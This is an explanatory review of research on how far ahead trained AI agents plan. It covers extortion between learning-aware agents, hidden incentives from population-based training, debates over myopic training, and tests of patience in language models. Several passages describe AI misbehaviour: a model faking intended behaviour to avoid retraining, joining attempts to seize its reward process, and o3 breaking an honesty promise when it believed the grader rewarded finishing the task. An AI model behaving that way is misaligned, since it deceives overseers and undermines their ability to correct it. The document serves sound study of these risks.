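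Two extortionate agents cannot both succeed. When Meulemans and colleagues made them play each other, their attempts to teach each other to cooperate pushed both towards real cooperation. But a group of only learning-aware agents, starting from scratch, stayed in mutual defection. They all updated only after the long episode, so none could observe another learning, which put them in the same position as independent learners. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the group also contained ordinary learners. Playing against ordinary learners moved the learning-aware agents away from constant defection, and playing against each other moved them away from extortion.

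LOLA's behaviour fits the same account, because its agents also did worse with a longer horizon. They cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead in their partner's learning, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in a simplified version of CleanUp, a game in which two agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. An agent can leave the cleaning to its partner, or zap the partner to freeze it temporarily. In mixed groups, learning-aware agents cleaned more, zapped each other less and earned more than agents trained with the older methods. Against ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents left most of the cleaning to their partners but did enough to increase the supply of apples. They earned about 60 per cent more than agents trained with the older methods, and their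 partners earned about 40 per cent more than those agents' partners. The exploited partners were therefore better off than they would have been with a less far-sighted agent, though they received less than an equal share.

### Training with varied partners

Cooperation may not require this special machinery. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could remember a whole game of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs, which chose each move based on the last round, using fixed, randomly drawn probabilities. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves and adapt before the game ended.

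Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other under two algorithms, one of them a standard method. When the researchers removed the fixed programs, the agents fell into mutual defection. The same happened when they kept the programs but told each agent who its partner was, which suggests that cooperation depends on agents having to identify their partners.

To trace the cause, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against the fixed programs, and it learned to find the best response to each during the game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because an agent that adapts quickly to its partner can be taught to accept a bad deal. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation, within each game and from one game to the next. Adapting within a game thus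 replaced the ordinary learners that Meulemans and colleagues had needed in the group.

Variety among partners had the opposite effect in Kasberger and colleagues' groups of ten. Their agents remembered only one round, so they could hardly tell partners apart, and every partner was another learner of the same kind. Together, the two results suggest that varied partners help only if the agent remembers enough to recognise what kind of partner it faces and some partners respond reliably from the start of training.

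Weis and colleagues think their approach should suit large language models, which already train on varied material and adapt to what they read, but so far they have tested it only with small networks in the prisoner's dilemma. The extortion experiments also point to a risk in deploying such agents. A supplier that adjusts its terms to keep a customer paying resembles the frozen agent, and a purchasing agent trained on how suppliers adapt might learn to pay only as often as needed to keep deliveries coming.

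## Keeping the learned horizon close to the intended one

The learning-aware agents looked ahead to their partners' updates because researchers had deliberately lengthened their episodes. A horizon can also change by accident. An agent trained with γ = 0 may still behave as if it were investing in the future, and an agent trained on month-long episodes may plan for the next decade.

### An agent that plays against its past self

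*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a game small enough to trace the causes of such accidents. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so its reward depends on its current and previous moves.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated on the last step | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected on the last step | −1 | −0.5 |

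Whatever the agent did before, defecting gives it 0.5 points more now than cooperating would, but 1 point less at the next step. Choosing to cooperate therefore changes the agent's discounted total by −0.5 + γ, which increases it only if γ is above 0.5. In the long run, an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5.

Krueger and colleagues set γ = 0, so the agents should have defected. They wanted defection here because they were looking for a reliable way to stop AI systems from acting to gain later rewards. Their main worry was a news recommender that improves its accuracy by changing its readers until their clicks are easy to predict. A recommender that ignores later rewards has no incentive to do this.

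An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would raise the reward, and "revealed" if the learning algorithm would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 leaves the incentive to cooperate present but is supposed to hide it. A behaviour may still occur by chance when the incentive for it is hidden.

Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it, almost never learned to act on the incentive. An agent's previous move affects its reward by the same amount whether it now cooperates or defects. Over many steps, this effect cancels out when the two actions are compared, leaving only the half point it loses by cooperating.

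### Selection can see further than the learner

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, so developers use it to tune those settings. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but the agents often ended up cooperating when the population was large and the intervals were short.

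Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p on every step. In these runs, selection depended on each agent's reward on the last step of the interval. The expected reward on that step is p from the previous move, minus p/2 for the present one, minus 1/2, which equals (p − 1)/2 and is highest at p = 1. The agent's own updates therefore push p down while selection pushes it up. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative agents, and short intervals create more chances to copy them.

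To check this explanation, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agents to maximise their summed reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated again, but only when T was greater than 1. Population-based training, however, had produced cooperation even when it selected after every step, so that cooperation must have had another cause.

Krueger and colleagues work through the start of a simplified example, and the later rows below continue it using the same rules. Five agents have all been cooperating when agent 1 switches to defecting. Selection acts after every step, and the agents don't otherwise learn.

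| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | None, as agent 1 becomes a copy of agent 2 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | None, as agent 1 becomes a cooperator again |
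| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

A defecting agent gains an advantage once in each environment, and after that its own earlier defections lower its reward. Selection is based on the reward from only one step, but that reward depends on the agent's previous move, which was probably the same as its current one. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it scores well.

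### Q-learning without foresight

The same correlation can affect a single agent even without outer selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0 in the same game. The agent couldn't see its previous move, so it kept just two numbers, its average reward from cooperating and its average reward from defecting. It usually took the action with the higher average but acted at random on a tenth of the steps. In three of the first five runs, it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Ten of the full 30 runs, including those three, showed the same pattern.

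While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional defection earns 0.5, which raises the average reward for defecting until the agent switches to defecting. Repeated defection then earns −0.5 each time, so the average falls and the agent switches back. In the cooperative runs, the averages for both actions stayed around −0.07, which means that about 43 per cent of defections and about 93 per cent of cooperative moves came straight after a cooperative move. Since the agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, these figures imply that it cooperated on about 86 per cent of steps, in line with what the researchers observed.

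In the other runs, the agent settled on defection and had no reason to switch, since defecting averaged about −0.45 and cooperating about −0.92.

To produce the cooperative runs, the researchers gave the agent one invented memory of earning −0.5 by defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often such accidents happen in practice, but it shows that they can last. Runs of 50,000 steps, instead of the usual 3,000, gave the same pattern.

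None of these agents gave any weight to future reward. Each REINFORCE agent was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it had no way to represent a next step. An observer who inferred the agents' horizon from their behaviour would conclude that γ was above 0.5, when it was 0.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves agents between copies of the environment. With ten agents and ten copies, each agent takes one step in a copy and then moves to the next. If it cooperates, the extra point goes to the agent that arrives after it. Under population-based training, cooperating therefore raises a rival's score, which makes the cooperator less likely to survive selection.

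In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. Swapping also worked in a prediction task where a model could deliberately guess one number badly to make another easier to predict on the next step.

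Context swapping failed in a simulated news service, where a recommender chose articles for ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender showed them, and they used the service more if the top article suited their interests. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy, made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the service. Recommenders trained this way also changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, but only once accuracy passed 60 per cent. Context swapping barely affected the drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the user populations in the different copies of the environment diverge, and a recommender that has adapted to one population doesn't suit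 the next.

The recommender results come from a crude model in which showing an article always changes its reader. They show that selection can speed up a harmful drift, but not how much of the drift on real platforms is due to selection.

A developer who wants far-sighted agents has to avoid swapping their contexts by accident. Suppose a training system rotates purchasing agents among simulated suppliers every day to give them variety. If an agent cheats a supplier on Monday, a different agent faces the angry supplier on Tuesday. Raising the discount factor γ would not help, because the first agent's later rewards come from suppliers it has not yet cheated.

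Krueger and colleagues designed the game as a unit test, a quick check that a developer can run on a learning algorithm before using it for anything important. The agent should defect when γ = 0 and cooperate when γ = 0.9. If either result is wrong, some part of the training other than γ is setting the horizon.

### The period that training rewards

The word "episode" obscures this problem because it can refer to two different periods. Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for the unit that developers have chosen, and "incentivised episode" for the period over which training actually pushes a model to care about consequences. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the intuitive episode is one step. The incentivised episode is also one step with REINFORCE alone, but population-based training makes it longer.

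Language models provide a less artificial example. Carlsmith points out that training a model to predict text gives it a reason to look beyond the next token, even if the developer calls the prediction of one token an episode. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the work done at one position in the text is available at later positions. Training therefore rewards a model for doing work now that helps it predict later tokens.

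Developers also select among models by hand when they compare training runs and keep the best one. If they judge the runs by results over a longer period than one episode, this selection is in effect an outer loop. Its influence may be small. Choosing the best of 1,000 models supplies at most about ten bits of information, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no choices, while gradient descent may adjust billions of numbers thousands of times. Carlsmith also expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in some cases. But gradient descent on short episodes puts no direct pressure on a model's goals for what happens after the episode, so even weak pressure from selection could matter.

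A careful reading of the training code should reveal many of these incentives, and Carlsmith also recommends experiments. Even a perfect account of the incentivised episode would not tell developers which goals the model learns, because goals can extend beyond the training signal that shaped them.

### Do long episodes produce goals that outlast them?

If a developer trains the purchasing agent on month-long episodes so that it learns to expect retaliation, could the agent come to care about the next ten years?

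The main argument against a model learning a goal that extends beyond the training episode is that training penalises such a goal whenever it changes the model's behaviour. Carlsmith observes that if an episode lasts a month, a model that gives up reward within that month for something later will score worse, and training will make that behaviour less common. The same applies to a five-minute episode.

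The penalty for caring about rounds after the episode may be small, however. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma against grim trigger, mutual cooperation earns 40 points and defecting against a cooperator earns 50. Over 100 rounds, an agent that cares only about the episode cooperates 99 times and defects at the end, for 4,010 points. An agent that also cares about rounds after the episode cooperates throughout, for 4,000. The 10-point difference is about 0.25% of the higher score, compared with 11% in a two-round episode. An algorithm that scores each action separately can still penalize cooperation in the last round. One that gives the whole episode a single score, as GRPO does, may not distinguish so small a difference from noise. If this example carries over to real training, longer episodes weaken the pressure that keeps an agent's goals limited to the episode.

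A model that wants something ten years from now, and understands that training will change it if it scores badly, has a reason to fake the intended behavior and score as well as possible now. If it does, training doesn't penalize its long-term goal at all.

Some alignment researchers think training could even create long-term goals for this reason. Suppose the purchasing agent has learned to care only about the cash balance, although the grader also counts deliveries. Two changes would raise its score. It could start to care about deliveries, or it could start to care about cash over many years and so attend to deliveries for now to avoid retraining. Gradient descent will tend towards whichever change is easier to make. Nobody knows which is easier, and the answer may differ between models. The second change also requires an agent that already understands a good deal about its own training.

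Carlsmith expects long episodes to make a difference because of the habits of thought they develop. A model that trains on month-long tasks practises predicting consequences weeks away and noticing opportunities that take a long time to produce benefits. It needs these skills to pursue a long-term goal effectively. If it already has them, training has less to build before such a goal affects its behaviour.

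Carlsmith also has a vaguer intuition that a model that cares about a whole year is more likely to drop the time limit than one that cares about five minutes. This intuition is hard to defend. "Forever" may be a simpler target than "until midnight on Friday" because it needs no date, but "a month" is no more complicated than "five minutes", so simplicity alone gives no reason to think longer episodes make dropping the limit more likely.

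Long episodes carry a risk even if the model doesn't care about anything after the episode ends. In a month-long episode, a model that cares only about its reward within the month has a reason to join any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would succeed in that time. A developer who lengthens episodes to cover retaliation by suppliers therefore also gives the model a reason to join slower takeovers.

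### Short episodes with long-term aims

Long episodes soon become impractical. A company that wants an AI to maximise the company's profit over the next year can't wait a year for each attempt. It can instead watch the AI work for an hour and reward whatever looks likely to raise next year's profit. The reward then depends on somebody's forecast of the consequences, and that forecast can extend any length of time past the end of the episode.

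Carlsmith thinks the AI might learn from this either to please the forecaster, which is a short-term goal, or to care about next year's profit itself, as the company hoped. The second is a beyond-episode goal that the company has created deliberately. If the forecaster is good and hard to fool, an AI that simply pursues profit will do as well as one that studies the forecaster, and perhaps better, because it spends no effort studying the forecaster.

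Rewards based on a forecast may distinguish poorly between goals. An overseer may be able to tell that a plan will probably make money over three years but not whether it will also seriously harm others. A reward given after three years could take that harm into account. If the reward is based on a forecast instead, an AI that wants profit by honest means and an AI that wants profit by any means may score the same for a long time. The company would then have given its AI a long horizon without controlling which of these goals it has.

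Training the purchasing agent raises a milder form of this problem. If an overseer marks the agent down for cheating a supplier, reasoning that the supplier will find out next spring, the agent could learn to value lasting relationships, or it could learn to cheat only in ways the overseer wouldn't expect a supplier to discover.

Carlsmith concludes that long episodes and short episodes with long-term aims both make a model more likely to develop the kind of goal that motivates scheming. Developers might avoid both methods by building agents from components that they never train on the long-term result. Carlsmith thinks such agents could still behave in some of the same dangerous ways.

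### The dispute over myopic training

Other researchers would avoid long-term rewards altogether. Under myopic training, γ is 0 and the agent's only reward for an action is an overseer's approval of it. Supporters and critics agree that this needn't produce an agent that thinks only about the present, but they disagree about whether it is still worth doing.

The critics start from a piece of algebra. Suppose the overseer understands the repeated game against grim trigger and wants the agent to act as if γ were 0.9. While the partner is cooperating, the overseer gives 400 points of approval for cooperating and 275 for defecting, which are the long-run values worked out earlier. Once the partner has begun to punish, the best available approval is 250. An agent with γ = 0 that trains on these marks learns to cooperate. Now convert each mark into an ordinary reward by subtracting 0.9 times the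 best approval available on the next step:

400 − 0.9 × 400 = 40 and 275 − 0.9 × 250 = 50.

These are the original payoffs of the game. The same conversion works for any set of approval marks M and any γ below 1,

reward = M(now) − γ × (best M on the next step),

so every myopic scheme has a far-sighted counterpart with the same best actions. If an agent benefits from predicting the partner's response under one scheme, it also benefits under the other. Setting γ = 0 has moved the forecasting of consequences into the marks, and the agent may have to learn to do the same forecasting to earn them.

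Defenders of myopic training reply that the schemes differ once people make mistakes. A small error in an ordinary reward can make an extreme plan score best. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game found that it could score more by going round in circles than by finishing the race. A person who had to approve each move would have rejected that. The critics answer that a person handing out rewards would have stopped it too, and that the benefit therefore comes from the supervision.

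Critics also object that training by approval requires a very capable overseer. The developers of the Go program AlphaGo needed only to tell it whether it had won. To train it by approval, they would have needed an overseer who could judge each move better than the program could. Defenders hope to provide such overseers by giving people AI assistance, such as counterarguments generated by a second model. The two sides could also compromise by letting the overseer see the results before rating each action. An overseer can judge an email to a supplier much better after reading the reply, but waiting also gives the agent time to influence the overseer.

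*Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example of this from Richard Ngo, one of the critics. An agent plans to write a novel that contains propaganda in favour of AI. The propaganda may persuade the overseer if they read it before marking the novel, but they can't judge the novel well without reading it. An overseer who refuses approval whenever they are unsure will end up with an agent that does only simple things with obvious benefits.

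The post describes other ways an agent that cares only about the present step could act for the sake of later ones. In a variant of the earlier button example, pressing the button still earns 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on, and thinks its own choice reveals what earlier agents chose, expects 1 − 10q points from pressing, where q is the chance that it comes after step 1,000. If q is above 10 per cent, it leaves the button alone. A model that can't tell whether it is still in training might follow the same logic and behave well for the wrong reason.

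One proposed solution is to give the agent a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which it would always defect against copies of itself and never doubt which step it was on. But such an agent would often do better by rewriting itself to follow a different decision theory, so the solution may not last. A commenter on the post expects standard policy-gradient training to teach agents to defect in such situations if the training includes them, but expects selection between whole policies to favour collusion, as Krueger and colleagues' results suggest.

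The critics seem right that setting the discount factor γ to 0 guarantees little about how an agent thinks. But the algebra shows that a developer can teach an agent cooperative behavior, such as paying its suppliers, without rewarding it for later events, as long as the overseer foresees that unpaid suppliers would retaliate. The developer then relies on the overseer's horizon, which is easier to examine than the agent's.

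### Reward-seeking in current models

Whether a trained model cares about what happens after its reward stops depends partly on whether it cares about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

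A model that aims to satisfy its grader is hard to tell from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because a good grader rewards the same behaviour. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader prefers something different doesn't reliably reveal which aim it has, since models often recognise the message as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news stories and academic papers. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and the developer's leadership another, and the other copy read the reverse. If each style is then more common in the code of the copy that read that the grader prefers it, the model is following the grader's preference.

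The method was first tested on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly took the grader's side as the run went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little. They also gave the model a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

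| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Breaking the promise is a defection, and this model was deterred by the verdict it expected from the grader. If the purchasing agent were like this, it would pay suppliers for as long as it believed its grader took their reaction into account. Its horizon would be whatever it believed the grader's horizon to be. It is unclear what would deter it when no grader is watching.

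Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The first model's horizon could be no longer than the episode, while the second would have a goal that extends beyond it. Their method can't separate the two, because both do what they expect the grader to approve of. The rise in reward-seeking over the run is therefore compatible with either a short learned horizon or a very long one.

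The finding may also not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested. Training on cheating seems to make a large difference. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

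The variety of the training may also matter. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 updates. If all of them come from one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If they come from 100 environments, each such habit is reinforced about ten times, but reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader rewards, can still be reinforced all 1,000 times. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

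Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) puts such arguments in measurable terms. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and its developers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

Weighing distant consequences, like working out what the grader wants, is a general strategy, at least when many of the training tasks are long. If the toy model's result carries over, training on varied long tasks might spread this habit beyond the situations the developers intended. This is an extrapolation, because Højmark and colleagues did not vary episode length and Carlsmith's case for a link between long episodes and long-term goals is theoretical. A developer could test the link by training copies of one model on the same tasks, using day-long episodes for some and month-long episodes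 for others, and then offering each copy a choice whose benefits arrive a year later.

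## Measuring how far ahead a trained system looks

A copy in that experiment might turn down the benefit due in a year because it does not care about next year, doubts that the benefit will arrive, or expects the developer to have replaced it by then. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A purchasing agent that pays a correct invoice may be thinking of the supplier's future terms, but it would also pay if cheating saved too little to tempt it, or if it disliked cheating and never considered the future.

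A tester can tell some of these explanations apart, but only by using a series of choices and changing the right thing from one choice to the next.

### A test with a delayed punishment

Suppose an agent that defects gains 10 points now and loses 15 points d steps later. An agent with discount factor γ cooperates if 15γᵈ ≥ 10, which means γᵈ ≥ 2/3. The tester lengthens the delay one step at a time until the agent defects. If it cooperates at a delay of four steps and defects at five, γ lies between (2/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.904 and (2/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.922, which gives an effective horizon of 10 to 13 steps.

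This calculation assumes that the agent values the points as the tester does, feels certain that the punishment will come, has no other objection to cheating, discounts by the same factor at every step and always picks the option it values more. If one of the first three assumptions is false, or the agent expects that its developer may shut it down, the same switch between four and five steps implies a different γ:

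| What the agent is like | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As the tester assumes | 0.904–0.922 | 10–13 steps |
| Gives the punishment only an 80% chance of coming | 0.955–0.964 | 22–28 steps |
| Values the gain at 8 points instead of 10 | 0.855–0.882 | 7–8 steps |
| Dislikes cheating as much as losing 4 points | 0.795–0.833 | 5–6 steps |
| Expects a 2% risk of shutdown at every step | 0.922–0.941 | 13–17 steps |

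A second round with a larger punishment removes much of this uncertainty. The agent cooperates if qLγᵈ ≥ G, where L is the size of the punishment, q is the agent's confidence that it will come, and G is what cheating is worth to the agent after subtracting any distaste. If the tester doubles L, γᵈ can fall to half its previous value before the agent defects, so the longest delay that still deters it grows by ln 2/(−ln γ) steps. This increase is the half-life of a reward and doesn't depend on q or G, so the tester can measure γ without knowing either. The tester knows each switching point only to within a step, so a larger increase in L gives a better estimate. Multiplying L by 16, for example, lengthens the delay by four half-lives.

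The method still assumes that losing 30 points is twice as bad for the agent as losing 15. It also can't distinguish impatience from a risk that builds up with every step, such as shutdown, because the chance of avoiding shutdown at each step multiplies γ. A developer who mistakes an expected risk of shutdown for impatience may be surprised when the agent learns that it won't be shut down and starts to plan much further ahead.

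### What choices can reveal in principle

Economists have long wanted to infer patience from behaviour, for example to predict how households will respond to a regulation that raises their future costs. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) restates an early negative result that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. For any behaviour and any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, some set of payoffs makes that behaviour optimal.

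Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work alongside inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. They explain the problem by counting unknowns. An agent that remembers one round of a prisoner's dilemma can face four situations, so its behaviour consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each situation. Even if a researcher knows how the environment works and the payoff of one action in every situation, four payoffs and the discount factor are still unknown. Four probabilities are not enough to determine these five unknowns.

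They also give a trivial solution that fits any behaviour, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent already takes it. Every situation then has the same future value, so the agent behaves the same way under any discount factor, including γ = 0. The central issue in the dispute over myopic training was a similar equivalence between short-sighted and far-sighted reward schemes.

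Researchers get around this with an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects the agent's future payoffs but not its present ones. Examples of such variables are a textbook's resale price next year and the delay before a punishment. Abbring and Daljord proved that one such restriction in general only narrows the discount factor to a finite set of possible values (leaving aside values very close to 1), although many economists had believed it was enough to determine the exact value.

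An agent's choices can fit two different values of the discount factor γ. In a simplified example, cooperating gains the agent 5 points at the next step and loses it 5 points at the step after, so cooperating is worth 5γ − 5γ² to the agent. If its choices show that it values cooperating at 0.8 points, γ could be 0.2 or 0.8. At 0.2 the agent gives the later loss little weight, and at 0.8 the gain and the loss nearly cancel. The delayed-punishment test avoids this ambiguity because a single later loss always matters more to a more patient agent. A realistic supplier could reintroduce the ambiguity, for instance by offering a discount to settle the dispute and raising its prices afterwards.

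The researcher must also make an assumption about why agents choose inconsistently. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that every discount factor between 0 and 1 remains possible if almost nothing is known about the hidden influences on choice. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) replaces exclusion restrictions with assumptions about the shape of the payoffs.

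AI developers have an advantage over economists here, since they can put copies of the same agent into as many environments as they like. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its rewards up to a constant. They cite another proof that watching experts with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors. A developer could try the second method on copies trained with different values of γ. This would presumably work only if the copies had learned the same goals, and changing γ may change their goals too.

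### Discounting that isn't exponential

A trained system need not discount by a constant factor. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+kt), describes people better. A system trained in short episodes might instead count all rewards up to some number of steps away and none beyond. All three kinds of agent could switch between four and five steps in the first round of the test, but they would behave differently in later rounds.

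| Kind of discounting | What the first round implies | Longest delay at which losing 30 points deters | Present weight of losing 100 points in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ of 0.904–0.922 | 10–13 steps | 0.6–1.7 points |
| Hyperbolic | k of 0.1–0.125 | 16–19 steps | 14–17 points |
| Fixed cut-off | Counts 4 steps ahead | 4 steps | 0 points |

The hyperbolic agent refuses 10 points for a betrayal that will lose it 100 points in 50 steps, while the other two agents accept. A tester who had run only the first round and assumed exponential discounting would mispredict this refusal. Testing several sizes of punishment guards against this mistake, because each doubling of the punishment adds the same number of steps to the longest delay at which the agent still refuses only if the agent discounts exponentially. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete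 Choice Models* (2025) makes a related point about people who put extra weight on the present. Their behaviour depends on two discount factors, so a researcher needs at least two exclusion restrictions to identify both factors.

Hyperbolic agents also change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent with k = 1 that can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (+30). Before buying, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A "resolute" agent exercises anyway, a "naïve" one buys the membership and goes home, and a "sophisticated" one foresees the problem and never buys. Only exponential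 discounting rules out such reversals.

A naïve purchasing agent could sign a contract intending to pay and then dispute the bill when it arrived. A tester who asked it about the bill a month in advance would find it patient, so the test has to take place when the agent is tempted not to pay.

Skalse and Abate also proved a limit on what any such measurement can predict. Suppose an observer has unlimited data on how an agent behaves with one discount function. In almost any environment with a definite end, the observer still can't work out how an agent with the same rewards would behave with another discount function, if the two functions discount the next step by different amounts. So a developer who sees an impatient agent cheat its suppliers can't conclude that a more patient version would pay them without also knowing the agent's rewards.

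The problem is much easier if the rewards are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) infers the discount function from when a decision-maker switches between actions, since both actions must be equally valuable at that moment. The delayed-punishment test relies on the same idea. The researcher sets the rewards in a small game, but nobody can be sure what a language model values.

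### Asking language models about money

Most tests of patience in language models have used questions about money or other rewards. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, included some as a check for myopia. The models chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, which shows which option they prefer but doesn't give a discount rate. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, estimated how much delayed money a model treats as equal to a sum today. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers well, an exponential curve fitted them poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was better in more capable models. If these models act as they answer, a single discount factor γ will not describe their behavior accurately.

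*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. The researchers gave several models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later, then fitted the hyperbolic discount rate k, with delays measured in days. The human figures come from earlier research on addiction.

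| Respondent | k | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |

All the models' rates were below 0.005, which makes them look several times more patient than people. The picture changed when the researchers searched for each switching point directly, by adjusting the later sum until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B's median rate rose to 0.018 and its mean to 0.076, both above the human control figure. (No people took this version, so the comparison is loose.)

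When the model had to reason before answering, it often refused to wait even for 20 times the immediate sum, the most the search offered. It reached a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 when it answered directly. On one question, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which would require a k of at least 2.7, about 200 times the human rate. When offered a smaller delayed sum on the same question, it had cited inflation as a reason not to wait.

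Some answers contradicted the reasoning that came before them. Playing a heroin user, Qwen3-4B explained why it wanted $47 today and then chose to wait 160 days for $925. When the delayed amount was $924, it gave almost the same explanation but took the $47. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 instead of taking $54 at once, because waiting might help with impulse control. Answers like these are hard to reconcile with a stable discount rate.

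Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could use a time horizon stated in the prompt. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, and told them to pick whichever brought the most benefit within a given period. If the period is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the $20,000 at least 95 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied most closely, chose it about half the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same payment in at most 6 per cent of cases, so it was mostly choosing by position.

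The researchers are less impressed by the Claude models' success, which they attribute to a simple rule of taking the early money for any period under ten years. But that rule gives the right answer wherever the test has one, and a model that reasoned carefully would also switch suddenly at ten years. Better evidence for their view is that, for periods of 20 and 50 years, the smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on the order of the options.

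For some models, the order of the options also decided the answer when the prompt gave no period. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94 per cent of the time when that option came second and 17 per cent when it came first. Its overall rate of 55 per cent looks like moderate patience, but a tester who used only one order would have concluded that the model was either very patient or very impatient. Claude Opus 4.7 chose to wait more than 90 per cent of the time in both orders.

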